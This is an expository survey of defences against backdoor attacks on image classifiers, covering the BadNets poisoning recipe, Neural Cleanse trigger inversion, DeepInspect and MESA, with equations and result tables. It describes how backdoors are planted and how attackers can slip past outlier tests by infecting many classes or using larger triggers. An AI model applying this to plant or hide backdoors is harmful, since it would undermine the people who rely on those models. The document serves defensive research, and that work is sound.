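# GAN-based defenses against backdoor attacks on image classifiers

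## Backdoored classifiers, trigger search and GANs

A backdoor is behaviour planted in an image classifier that makes it output a label the attacker chose, the target class, whenever an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, whatever else the image shows. The classifier is about as accurate as comparable models on images without the trigger, so the backdoor stays hidden. Some authors call backdoors "Trojans".

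Since 2019, researchers have used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to defend against such attacks. A GAN is a pair of neural networks: a generator that produces samples and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. Defenders use the generator to recover triggers, repair images that may contain one, or compensate for missing training data. Users of such a defence need to know how much of the backdoor remains and how much ordinary accuracy the classifier loses. GANs are also difficult to train, and a simpler method of searching for triggers already existed when the first GAN-based defences appeared, which raises doubt about whether adversarial training is worth the added difficulty.

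### Planting a backdoor

Most later work starts from the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), where the attacker trains a network on someone else's behalf. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps a small mark on a copy of each, gives the copies a false label, adds them to the training set and trains as usual. The architecture stays as the customer specified it. The network learns one more regularity in its data, that the mark predicts the label better than anything else in the picture.

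On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the mark was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and in some cases it was slightly lower. For every pairing, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91 per cent of stamped digits.

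BadNets also tested a harder case, a detector for US road signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The yellow-square model labelled 90.3 per cent of stop signs carrying the trigger as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a network without the backdoor. In a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it stuck on it, the model detected a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

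These experiments already include the two measures by which the field scores attacks and defences. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) define ASR this way in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, but the survey *Backdoor Learning* by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) counts all triggered images. By that definition, a perfect ten-class model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10 per cent on a balanced test set, because it would correctly assign the images from the target class to that class.

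A clean test set reveals nothing useful about a backdoor because none of its images carries the trigger. Most of the attacker's training set is correctly labelled, so ordinary training already raises accuracy on clean images. A customer can't realistically find the trigger by guessing either. A colour patch of 3×3 pixels has 27 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^65 possible patches, without counting the possible positions on the image.

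The average accuracies for road signs obscure one possible clue to the backdoor. In the model with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, was 76.3 per cent, against 88.3 per cent for the honestly trained network. A customer who had an honestly trained network of the same design might have noticed the difference, but would have had little need for the backdoored one.

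Retraining a backdoored model for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored US traffic sign model, kept its image-processing layers and retrained the rest on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent accurate on signs with the original trigger. A US model without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent.

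### What the defender holds

How well a user can defend against a backdoor depends on what they have access to. Li and colleagues group the cases by what the user got from outside. A user who downloads a dataset and trains the model at home has everything, including the poisoned images, and can look for those before training. A user who sends clean data to a cloud platform for training gets back weights that may be backdoored, but still has the data and can change the weights. A user who takes a finished model from a third party has the fewest options. They may get the weights without the data, or only a query interface, in which case they can filter inputs but cannot repair the model. Li and colleagues point out that a defence designed for a user with less access also works for one with more, which makes methods that need little access especially useful.

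In practice, defenders usually have to work from the finished model. TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, concentrated on this case because many organisations take models from vendors or public repositories and see little of the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, give the same reason for leaving out defences that look for poisoned data in a corpus.

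A defender who has a model's weights may not have clean images. Chen, Fu and colleagues argue in *DeepInspect* (2019) that training photographs often contain personal information and so are not shared with the model. They assume the defender knows only the input size, the number of classes and the confidence scores the model returns, which is much less than the method they set out to improve on requires.

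### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses trigger inversion, which recovers a possible trigger from a suspect model without seeing the attacker's trigger. It assumes that the defender has the model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power.

In a clean classifier, it takes a large change to move images of every kind into one chosen class. In a backdoored classifier, the attacker's small trigger does this for the target class. The smallest change that sends every image to that class therefore cannot be larger than the trigger, while the smallest change for any other class should be much larger. To find a backdoor, the defender measures the smallest change needed for each class and looks for one that is suspiciously small.

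To measure it, Wang and colleagues write a trigger as two objects. The pattern Δ holds colours and has the size of the image. The mask *m* holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position and fixes how far the pattern overwrites the image there:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here *i* and *j* give the pixel's position and *c* gives the colour channel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel; where it is 0, the pixel is unchanged; and values in between blend the two. The triggers in earlier attacks use only mask values of 0 and 1. The mask is continuous here so that gradient descent can adjust it.

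For a candidate class *y_t*, the search then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where *A* is the stamping operation above, *f* the suspect classifier, *X* the set of clean images and ℓ the cross-entropy loss. The first term is small when stamped images land in the candidate class. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, which is simply the sum of its values, so that a solid 4×4 square has norm 16. The weight λ sets the balance, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99 per cent of the clean images keep going to the candidate class. Only the mask and pattern change. The suspect model is a frozen classifier: its weights stay fixed, and it serves to score candidates.

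The defender repeats this search for every class to get one mask norm per class, which is slow when there are many classes. For a face recogniser with 1,283 identities, the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, and Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for the largest models they used. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early and completing it only for the most suspicious classes.

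### Deciding that one class is an outlier

Neural Cleanse uses medians to decide when a norm is too small, because an outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation. It finds the median of the norms, then computes the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the norms' distances from that median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is its norm's distance from the median divided by this scaled MAD. Neural Cleanse counts a class as infected if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

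In an invented example, a ten-class model has masks with norms 20, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70 and 75. The median is 60.5. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 8.5, 9.5, 14.5 and 40.5, so the MAD is 5.5, which scales to 5.5 × 1.4826 = 8.15. The smallest mask scores 40.5 / 8.15 = 4.97, far above the threshold, and the next smallest, 52, scores 1.04. With the ordinary mean (58) and standard deviation (15.0), the smallest mask would score only 2.5.

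The test can miss backdoors when many classes are infected. In the same example, suppose the attacker planted five backdoors, with norms 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 in place of the five smallest. The median falls to 44.5, the scaled value rises to 31.1, and the smallest mask now scores 0.79, so every infected class passes. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. On MNIST, they could detect at most three infected classes out of ten. On GTSRB, a set of German road signs with 43 classes, detection became very difficult above eight infected classes.

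The threshold also applies to each class separately, which raises the chance of a false alarm. About 2.3 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below its centre, so a clean model with ten independent classes has roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one flag. The observed results were better. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four made with the BadNets recipe and two with the "Trojan Attack", which designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons inside the network. All six scored above 3, and all the matching clean models stayed below 2. But in the 1,283-identity face model, the test flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the backdoor's target class.

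Every trigger the search returned had an ASR above 97.5 per cent, but some differed from the attacker's. For the road signs, the recovered mask had a norm of 14.71, close to the true trigger's 16, and was in the same corner. In one of the Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger had a norm of 311, against 3,481 for the true one, and was in a different part of the image. These mismatches occur because a model can respond to patterns its attacker never used, and the search returns the smallest pattern it can find that activates the backdoor.

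### Patching the model

A recovered trigger can also be used to repair the model. Patching means fine-tuning the model on images that carry the recovered trigger but keep their true labels, whereas the attacker trained it on triggered images with false labels. The loss on a stamped image is ℓ(*y*, *f*(*A*(*x*, *m*, Δ))), where *y* is the correct class. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of that sample and trained for one pass. For PubFig, a small set of celebrity faces, they used all the training data. They then measured ASR with the attacker's original trigger. As a control, they fine-tuned on clean images alone.

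| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after patching (%) | ASR after clean images only (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after patching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.90 | 0.57 | 93.37 | 98.54 | 97.69 |
| GTSRB road signs | 97.40 | 0.14 | 95.69 | 96.51 | 92.91 |
| YouTube Face | 97.20 | 6.70 | 95.10 | 97.50 | 97.90 |
| PubFig faces | 97.03 | 6.09 | 93.30 | 95.69 | 97.38 |
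| Trojan Square | 99.90 | 3.70 | 10.91 | 70.80 | 79.20 |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 71.40 | 78.80 |

In the four BadNets models, unlearning the recovered trigger is clearly what weakens the backdoor, since the control, fine-tuning on clean images alone, leaves it nearly intact. In the two Trojan Attack models, fine-tuning itself accounts for most of the reduction. The largest loss of accuracy, 3.6 points on the road signs, has little to do with unlearning the trigger, because the control lowered that model's accuracy slightly further, to 92.02 per cent.

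Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, which switches off the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger. In the Trojan Square model, pruning 30 per cent of the neurons in one layer cut the ASR of the recovered trigger to 10.1 per cent, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. In practice, a defender has only the recovered trigger to test with, and would have concluded that the repair had mostly succeeded. Every defence of this type carries the same risk.

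### Where the search falls short

The method assumes a small trigger that works the same way on every image, and an attacker can exploit each part of that assumption. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on the 32×32 road-sign images beyond 14×14 pixels, its mask norm could no longer be distinguished from those of the clean classes. The basic search also misses a backdoor that fires only for images of certain classes. Detecting one requires a search for every pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. A single mask and pattern also cannot describe a trigger that changes from image to image.

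Neural Cleanse did worse in independent tests than in the original ones. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, generated a large set of backdoored MNIST classifiers, and Neural Cleanse found anomalies in about 18 per cent of them. They had varied the triggers, the batch size and the share of poisoned data, and found that all of these affect whether a model learns the backdoor, so some of the missed models may have had only weak ones. Even so, 18 per cent is far below the original six out of six. *TABOR* (2019) also searches by optimisation but adds terms to the objective, drawn from heuristics and from work on explaining model decisions. It reported much better detection than Neural Cleanse.

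Trigger inversion as a general approach has held up better than its first version. Reese and colleagues judge it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though computationally intensive. They also describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model acquires without an attacker by learning a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An inversion method may well flag a class with such a weakness, which is a real vulnerability even though nobody planted it.

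### The two-player game and the missing samples

Neural Cleanse returns one trigger per class per run. If a backdoor responds to many patterns, a network that produces triggers on demand looks like a natural improvement, and in 2019 the GAN was an obvious candidate. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), had set it up as a game between two networks. The generator *G* turns random noise *z* into a sample, for instance an image. The discriminator *D* receives either a real sample or a generated one and outputs its estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Both play for the same quantity:

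$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator classifies real samples as real, and the second is high when it classifies generated samples as generated. Training the discriminator raises the sum, and training the generator lowers it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, with competition driving both to improve.

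Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the discriminator on a batch of real examples and a batch generated from noise. The second draws fresh noise and updates the generator, using the gradient that flows back through the discriminator. Early in training, the discriminator assigns generated samples such low probabilities of being real that this gradient almost vanishes. In practice, the generator therefore maximises log *D*(*G*(*z*)), which has the same fixed point as minimising log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) but gives a stronger gradient.

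For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where *p_g* is the distribution of generated samples. Where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones it outputs 0.75. When the two distributions coincide it outputs one half everywhere and can teach the generator nothing more, and Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the game's optimum. The proof assumes unlimited capacity. With actual neural networks the objective is neither convex in the generator's parameters nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold, as the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

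A defender who wants to train a GAN to generate triggers cannot compute the first term of the objective, which is an average over real samples. The real samples would have to be triggers that work on this model, and the defender has none. Qiao and colleagues treat this as the central difficulty of their work. A GAN needs samples drawn directly from the distribution it imitates, and even the attacker cannot provide them, because the attacker knows one trigger but not the others that the model has come to respond to.

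A defender can test a candidate trigger by stamping it on some images, running the suspect model on them, and counting how many it assigns to the suspected target class. A generator can train on that score without seeing an example of the real trigger, so *DeepInspect* puts the frozen suspect model in the discriminator's place. Unlike a discriminator, the frozen model does not improve as the generator does, and its output measures whether a pattern causes the suspected misclassification rather than whether it resembles real examples. How much of the GAN design remains after this substitution depends on the defensive task.

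A generator can be trained to produce trigger patterns or masks, which the frozen classifier scores. This extends Neural Cleanse by replacing its single mask and pattern with a network, while keeping the same outlier test and patching. No real trigger samples exist, so the first term of the standard GAN objective, which averages over real samples, cannot be computed.

**Restoring images.** In this approach, the generator takes an image that may carry a trigger and returns a version without it. A defender with enough clean images can use them as the real samples to train an ordinary GAN. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) describes one such system, which fills in the suspicious region of the image and can filter the inputs to any network. Restoring images doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the backdoor remains in them.

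Both the search and the patching described above need clean images, and a defender who received only a finished model may have none. Such a defender can use the model itself to synthesise substitutes. Chen and colleagues did this by model inversion, which adjusts an image by gradient descent until the suspect classifier assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. Later defences train a generator to produce the substitutes.

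## Generating triggers without training data (DeepInspect, 2019)

Chen and colleagues built DeepInspect for a defender who has a suspect classifier but no images to test it with. They objected that Neural Cleanse needs a clean dataset and access to the model's internals, and that it repeats its search for every class, which takes too long when there are thousands. DeepInspect reconstructs some images from the classifier and replaces the repeated search with a single generator that produces triggers for every class. Later authors disagree about whether it also works without access to the model's internals.

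### Reconstructing the images

DeepInspect begins with model inversion, which Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart had published in 2015 as an attack that exploits a model's confidence scores. For a chosen class *t*, the defender looks for an image *x* that minimises the cost

$$c(x) = 1 - f(x;t) + \text{AuxInfo}(x)$$

where *f*(*x*; *t*) is the probability the classifier gives to class *t*. An image that the classifier assigns to *t* with probability 0.02 costs 0.98, and one that reaches 0.99 costs 0.01. The last term is optional and holds any further constraint the defender wants to put on the image. Gradient descent changes the pixels until the cost is low, and the result goes into the substitute dataset with the label *t*. In their timing experiments, Chen and colleagues reconstructed five images per class, which makes 50 images for MNIST and 13,110 for a face recogniser with 2,622 identities.

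A low loss means only that the classifier is confident, so the image need not look like a real member of the class. In a backdoored model, some images reconstructed for the target class could also contain traces of the trigger, because the trigger easily produces high confidence in that class. This would do little harm to the trigger search, which has to get images from other classes misclassified as the target, but it could interfere with a later repair that trains on the same images. Chen and colleagues do not examine this possibility.

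### Training the generator

The generator *G*(*z*, *t*) takes random noise *z* and a class *t*, and outputs a pattern the size of the image. DeepInspect adds this pattern to a reconstructed image *x*, without the separate mask that Neural Cleanse uses. It trains the generator so that *D*(*x* + *G*(*z*, *t*)) = *t*, where *D* is the suspect classifier with frozen weights. The target class is chosen at random each time, so one generator learns to produce triggers for every class.

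Three losses guide the training:

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{nll}\big(D(x+G(z,t)),\,t\big)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{mse}\big(D_{\text{prob}}(x+G(z,t)),\,1\big)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{pert}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\big(0,\ \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1 - \text{thres}\big)\big]$$

The generator minimises their weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{pert}}$$

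*L*_trigger is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to class *t*. It is 2.30 when that probability is 0.1 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. This term prevents the generator from converging on patterns that leave the classifier's output unchanged.

*L*_GAN is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues call it a regular adversarial loss, which should stop *D* from telling the altered image from the original, but they do not define *D*_prob. In a standard GAN, it would be the estimated probability that an image is real, but a classifier of digits or faces has no such output. *D*_prob most likely means the probability *p* of class *t*, in which case *L*_GAN penalises the same failure as the first term, with (1 − *p*)² in place of −log *p*. If it is instead the highest probability of any class, *L*_GAN discourages patterns that leave the classifier undecided. *L*_GAN does not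 test whether the altered image looks natural under either reading.

*L*_pert penalizes large triggers. Without it, the generator could cover the whole input with a strong image of class *t*, which would work on any classifier, with or without a backdoor. The loss is zero until the sum of the pattern's absolute values passes a threshold the defender sets, then grows with the excess. Chen and colleagues choose the weights γ₁ and γ₂ so that the generated triggers have an ASR of at least 95 per cent. They note that a generator can learn working triggers for a clean classifier too, so a working trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if it is unusually small.

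DeepInspect keeps only the generator from a GAN and doesn't train a discriminator. Chen and colleagues still call the setup a conditional GAN, with the frozen classifier as a "fixed discriminator".

The DeepInspect paper also says that the generator learns the probability distribution of the triggers, but the losses give little support for this. None of the three losses rewards variety, so a generator that ignored the noise and always returned the best trigger for each class would score at least as well as one that returned many different triggers. DeepInspect may still produce varied triggers in practice.

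Chen and colleagues found that for 224×224-pixel images, a generator deep enough to produce full-size patterns required too much computation and was too unstable to train. They therefore trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and decodes it, on the reconstructed images. They placed its decoder between the generator and the classifier, so the generator only had to produce a code, which the decoder turned into a full-size pattern.

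### Testing only the lower half

The last step is an outlier test on the sizes of the generated triggers, one per class. DeepInspect takes the median of all the sizes but, unlike Neural Cleanse, computes the median absolute deviation only from the classes below that median. A class is suspicious if its distance from the median is more than twice this deviation after the usual scaling by 1.4826. Chen and colleagues call the ratio of the distance to the scaled deviation the deviation factor, which is a one-sided version of Neural Cleanse's anomaly index.

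Using only the lower half of the trigger sizes makes the test insensitive to classes that need unusually large triggers. Suppose ten classes have triggers of sizes 20, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 90, 100, 110 and 130. The median is 60.5. The median absolute deviation across all ten classes is 19, which scales to 28.2 and gives the smallest trigger an index of 1.44, so the test misses the backdoor. In the lower half, the deviations are 0.5, 2.5, 5.5, 8.5 and 40.5. Their median is 5.5, which scales to 8.15 and raises the index to 4.97.

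DeepInspect's test measures a trigger's size by the hinge term in *L*_pert, which is the amount by which the trigger exceeds the threshold, while Neural Cleanse uses the plain L1 norm of its mask. Subtracting the same threshold from every class's trigger size doesn't change the differences between classes, so the index changes only if some triggers fall below the threshold and count as zero.

Chen and colleagues associate the cutoff of 2 with a 5 per cent significance level, though for a one-sided test on a normal distribution it would be 2.3 per cent. At that rate, about 60 of the 2,622 classes in a clean face model would fall beyond the cutoff. Chen and colleagues report no index above 2 in any benign model, so the trigger sizes must have a much shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. This is good for the defender, but it makes the stated significance level a poor guide to the actual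 false alarm rate.

### Detection results

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored classifiers. Two were backdoored with the BadNets attack, using a 4×4 white square as the trigger, one on MNIST and one on the GTSRB road signs. The other three were backdoored with the Trojan Attack: an 18-layer ResNet with 1,000 classes, and two versions of a face recogniser with 2,622 identities, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark. The triggers covered between 1 and 7 per cent of the image. Each detection experiment was repeated ten times and the results averaged. The anomaly index was above 2 for all five backdoored models, ranging from 3.15 on GTSRB to 6.91 on the face model with the square, and below 2 for every benign model.

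They describe this as false positive and false negative rates of zero. Five backdoored models and at most five benign ones are too few to estimate either rate precisely. A detector that caught only 55 per cent of backdoored models would still catch all five about once in twenty attempts. The repeats add less evidence than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the classifiers each time or only reran the detector on the same ones.

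Chen and colleagues compared DeepInspect with Neural Cleanse using the reconstructed images for both methods. On GTSRB, they varied the size of the square trigger. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor at 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. In its original tests, which used real images, Neural Cleanse detected triggers on road signs up to 14×14 pixels, so the reconstructed images probably explain some of its misses here. When Chen and colleagues gave both methods clean data, the two performed about equally well. DeepInspect therefore has the advantage of tolerating poor images better, which its users need, but the results don't suggest that it searches better when good images are available.

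A second comparison, on MNIST, used one trigger that sent each image to a label picked at random from a set of target classes. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five targets but missed it with seven, while Neural Cleanse missed it in all three cases.

The miss occurs because, with seven of the ten classes infected, the median itself comes from an infected class. The success with five targets is more surprising. If all five had small triggers, the lower half of the list would contain only infected classes, and a class would be flagged only if it lay about three times as far from the median as a typical infected class. Either the backdoor must have been much easier to activate for some targets than for others, or some targets must have had triggers no smaller than those of clean classes.

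*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) traces this weakness to the outlier test, which needs many classes without a backdoor to establish a normal value and so cannot work with only two classes. Its method tests each class separately by measuring how often a minimal perturbation found for one image also changes the label of another. With a backdoor, this happens more than half the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the highest score was 0.87 for a model with three backdoors and 0 for a clean one. However, the method needs real images, three per class in that experiment.

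DeepInspect's running time depends mostly on the number of classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster on MNIST and 1.2 times faster on GTSRB, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster on the ResNet with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster on the face models. These figures include the time for model inversion in both methods and for auto-encoder training in DeepInspect. Chen and colleagues used the auto-encoder only for the ResNet and face models, so it's unclear how much of the speedup there comes from sharing one generator among all classes and how much from working in the auto-encoder's smaller space.

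Later papers only partly support the speedups reported in 2019. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) timed DeepInspect at 410 seconds and Neural Cleanse at 1,800 in *TrojanZoo*, a platform that reimplements backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), two of whom had worked on DeepInspect, say in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* that DeepInspect's running time "increases significantly for large models". This does not contradict the 2019 speedups, which were relative to a method that slows down even more as classes are added.

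Chen and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows the defence and chooses source and target classes so that the trigger is not noticeably smaller than those of other classes. They expect this to lower the index but weaken the attack somewhat, though they did not test it. For clean-label attacks, where the poisoned images keep their correct labels, they suggest checking every pair of source and target classes, but they did not test this either.

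### Patching with generated triggers

The trained generator can supply triggers for repairing the model. Chen and colleagues generated triggers for the class the test had identified and added them to 15 per cent of the reconstructed images, without changing the images' labels. Using no real images, they fine-tuned the classifier for ten epochs on these and the rest of the reconstructed set, except for another tenth held out to choose training settings.

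| Model | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Anomaly index before | Anomaly index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100.0 | 7.4 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 3.59 | 1.56 |
| GTSRB road signs | 98.9 | 8.8 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 3.15 | 1.42 |
| ResNet-18 (top-5 accuracy) | 98.3 | 9.4 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 3.82 | 1.67 |
| Trojan Square | 99.9 | 9.7 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 6.91 | 1.79 |
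| Trojan Watermark | 97.4 | 8.9 | 71.4 | 70.9 | 6.68 | 1.82 |

After patching, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, and three of the models improved, by up to one point on GTSRB. This is surprisingly good for fine-tuning on synthetic images. If the patching experiments used the same five images per class as the timing experiments, the MNIST model's fine-tuning set included only seven or eight images with triggers.

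After patching, the backdoor is much weaker but still works on roughly one triggered image in eleven. Ordinary error cannot explain this on the face models, because a clean classifier with 2,622 identities would assign almost no image to one particular person by chance. Neural Cleanse left a lower attack success rate on every model when it patched with real images. Chen and colleagues say that their own patching lowers the rate to about 3 per cent when it uses clean data, so most of the remaining attack success seems to come from the reconstructed images and not from the generated triggers.

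All five patched models had an index below 2, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they pass the check and are safe to deploy. That conclusion is too strong, because the same table shows that a model can pass even though the attacker's trigger still works 9.7 per cent of the time. An attacker who can submit the same stamped photograph under slightly different lighting may need only a few attempts to succeed.

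DeepInspect also lacks a control that fine-tunes the models on reconstructed images alone. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, fine-tuning without triggers achieved most of the repair of the Trojan Attack models, so the generated triggers may account for only part of the repair in the last three rows.

### Whether DeepInspect is a black-box method

Chen and colleagues present DeepInspect as the first black-box method for detecting backdoors. They argue that it can recover triggers without information about the model's internals, and that an outside service could run it with only API access.

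The training procedure they describe seems to need more. To update the generator's weights θ, gradient descent has to find out how the loss changes when the generator's output changes, and for the first two losses that path runs through the classifier. With *x′* = *x* + *G*(*z*, *t*), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D(x')}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial G(z,t)}{\partial \theta}$$

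The middle factor measures how the classifier's output changes with each value in the image. Backpropagation computes it exactly, but requires access to the classifier's weights. Chen and colleagues also use gradient descent for model inversion, which needs the same factor.

The simplest way to estimate the gradient from queries is to make a small change to one input value at a time and record the confidence scores. At every training step, this takes 784 extra queries per image on MNIST and 150,528 for a colour image of 224×224 pixels. *AEVA* (2021), a later detection method, uses a Monte Carlo estimate, inferring the gradient from the outputs for a number of altered inputs. This takes fewer queries but gives only an approximation. Chen and colleagues describe no such estimator and report no experiment in which the classifier was reachable only through queries.

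Later papers classify the method in different ways. Zhang and colleagues still call DeepInspect black-box, meaning that the user has no access to the architecture, the parameters or the training data. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, use a stricter definition, under which the user can run the model but cannot differentiate it, and any method that performs gradient descent on the model counts as white-box. They name only AEVA and B3D as earlier methods that meet their conditions, and they leave DeepInspect out of their comparison. Xiang and colleagues credit DeepInspect with constructing images by model inversion, but for the black-box case they cite a 2021 method by Dong and colleagues that queries the classifier. *TRIGS* (2023) describes DeepInspect's setting as access to the trained model without clean data.

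DeepInspect needs no data, and the defender doesn't have to examine the classifier's architecture, but the published procedure requires gradients through the classifier. This hardly matters to someone who has downloaded the model file. A customer of an online service that returns only confidence scores would need a way to estimate the gradients, which Chen and colleagues did not supply or test.

### Harder images

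DeepInspect's worst results come from TrojanZoo. Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks, mainly on CIFAR-10, and computed the anomaly index of the true target class. DeepInspect's average index ranged from 0.01 to 0.76 across the attacks, always below the cutoff of 2, while Neural Cleanse exceeded 2 on six of the eight. DeepInspect had detected BadNets on MNIST and GTSRB with scores above 3, but its index for BadNets on these models was 0.54, compared with 3.08 for Neural Cleanse.

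For BadNets, the triggers DeepInspect recovered had an average norm of 9.65, close to the true trigger's 9, whereas those from Neural Cleanse averaged 4.98. But DeepInspect's triggers overlapped less with the true trigger, scoring 0.25 against 0.55 for Neural Cleanse, where overlap is the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that either covers. The outlier test can still miss a trigger of about the right size if the generator finds equally small ones for the other classes.

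CIFAR-10 may be a harder case because its photographs vary far more within a class than handwritten digits or road signs do, so an image optimised for the classifier's confidence is less likely to resemble them. The TrojanZoo scores can't confirm this, because they measure the whole method rather than the images and the generator separately. DeepInspect also has several settings, including two loss weights, a threshold and the generator's architecture, and a reimplementation may use poor ones. Still, 80 models across eight attacks are much stronger evidence than the original five, and a defender with a model trained on natural photographs should not rely on the 2019 detection rates.

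Later repair methods train a generator to produce the substitute images, but detection may not require realistic ones. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Zhang and colleagues skip the inversion and start from random noise. They search for a small change to the noise that strongly activates the neurons in the classifier's last hidden layer, then record how much each class's score rises. In a backdoored model, this search tends to uncover the trigger, and the target class's score rises far more than the others.

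They tested the method on ten backdoored and ten clean models. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. With noise as the starting point, the area was 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With real photographs as the starting point, it was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on ImageNet. The method needs the classifier's weights. It is also less reliable for weak backdoors, and the area fell to 0.70 when the attacker's trigger worked only 30 per cent of the time.

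## Modelling the whole set of working triggers (MESA, 2019)

Neural Cleanse repairs a model with one recovered trigger per class, and DeepInspect's losses don't reward its generator for producing more than one. Qiao and colleagues found that a single recovered trigger can represent the backdoor poorly. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 classifier with one 3×3 trigger, then ran trigger inversion repeatedly with different random seeds. The runs returned many different patterns, which formed a continuous region in the space of all possible 3×3 triggers. Many had a higher ASR than the original trigger.

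The model had generalised from the one trigger in its training data to a family of triggers. Qiao and colleagues call this family the valid trigger distribution, in which triggers that work more often are more probable. An inversion run returns whichever member of the family it reaches. If that member is far from the attacker's trigger, patching may remove the model's response to the recovered trigger but leave much of its response to the original.

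Later research supports the basic finding. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a backdoored network maps many different pixel patterns to the same region of its internal features, so neutralising one is not enough. They compute alternative patterns separately for each image, whereas Qiao and colleagues looked for patterns that work on every image. *Lilith* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which patterns a model will generalise to.

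### Learning from a test instead of samples

A generator that covered the whole region would also cover the attacker's trigger, and a defender could use its output to repair the model. Ordinary GANs and variational autoencoders, another type of generative model, cannot learn the region without samples of real triggers. Testing random patches until enough of them work is impractical because each patch has 27 colour values. Qiao and colleagues rule out Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a space in small random steps, for the same reason.

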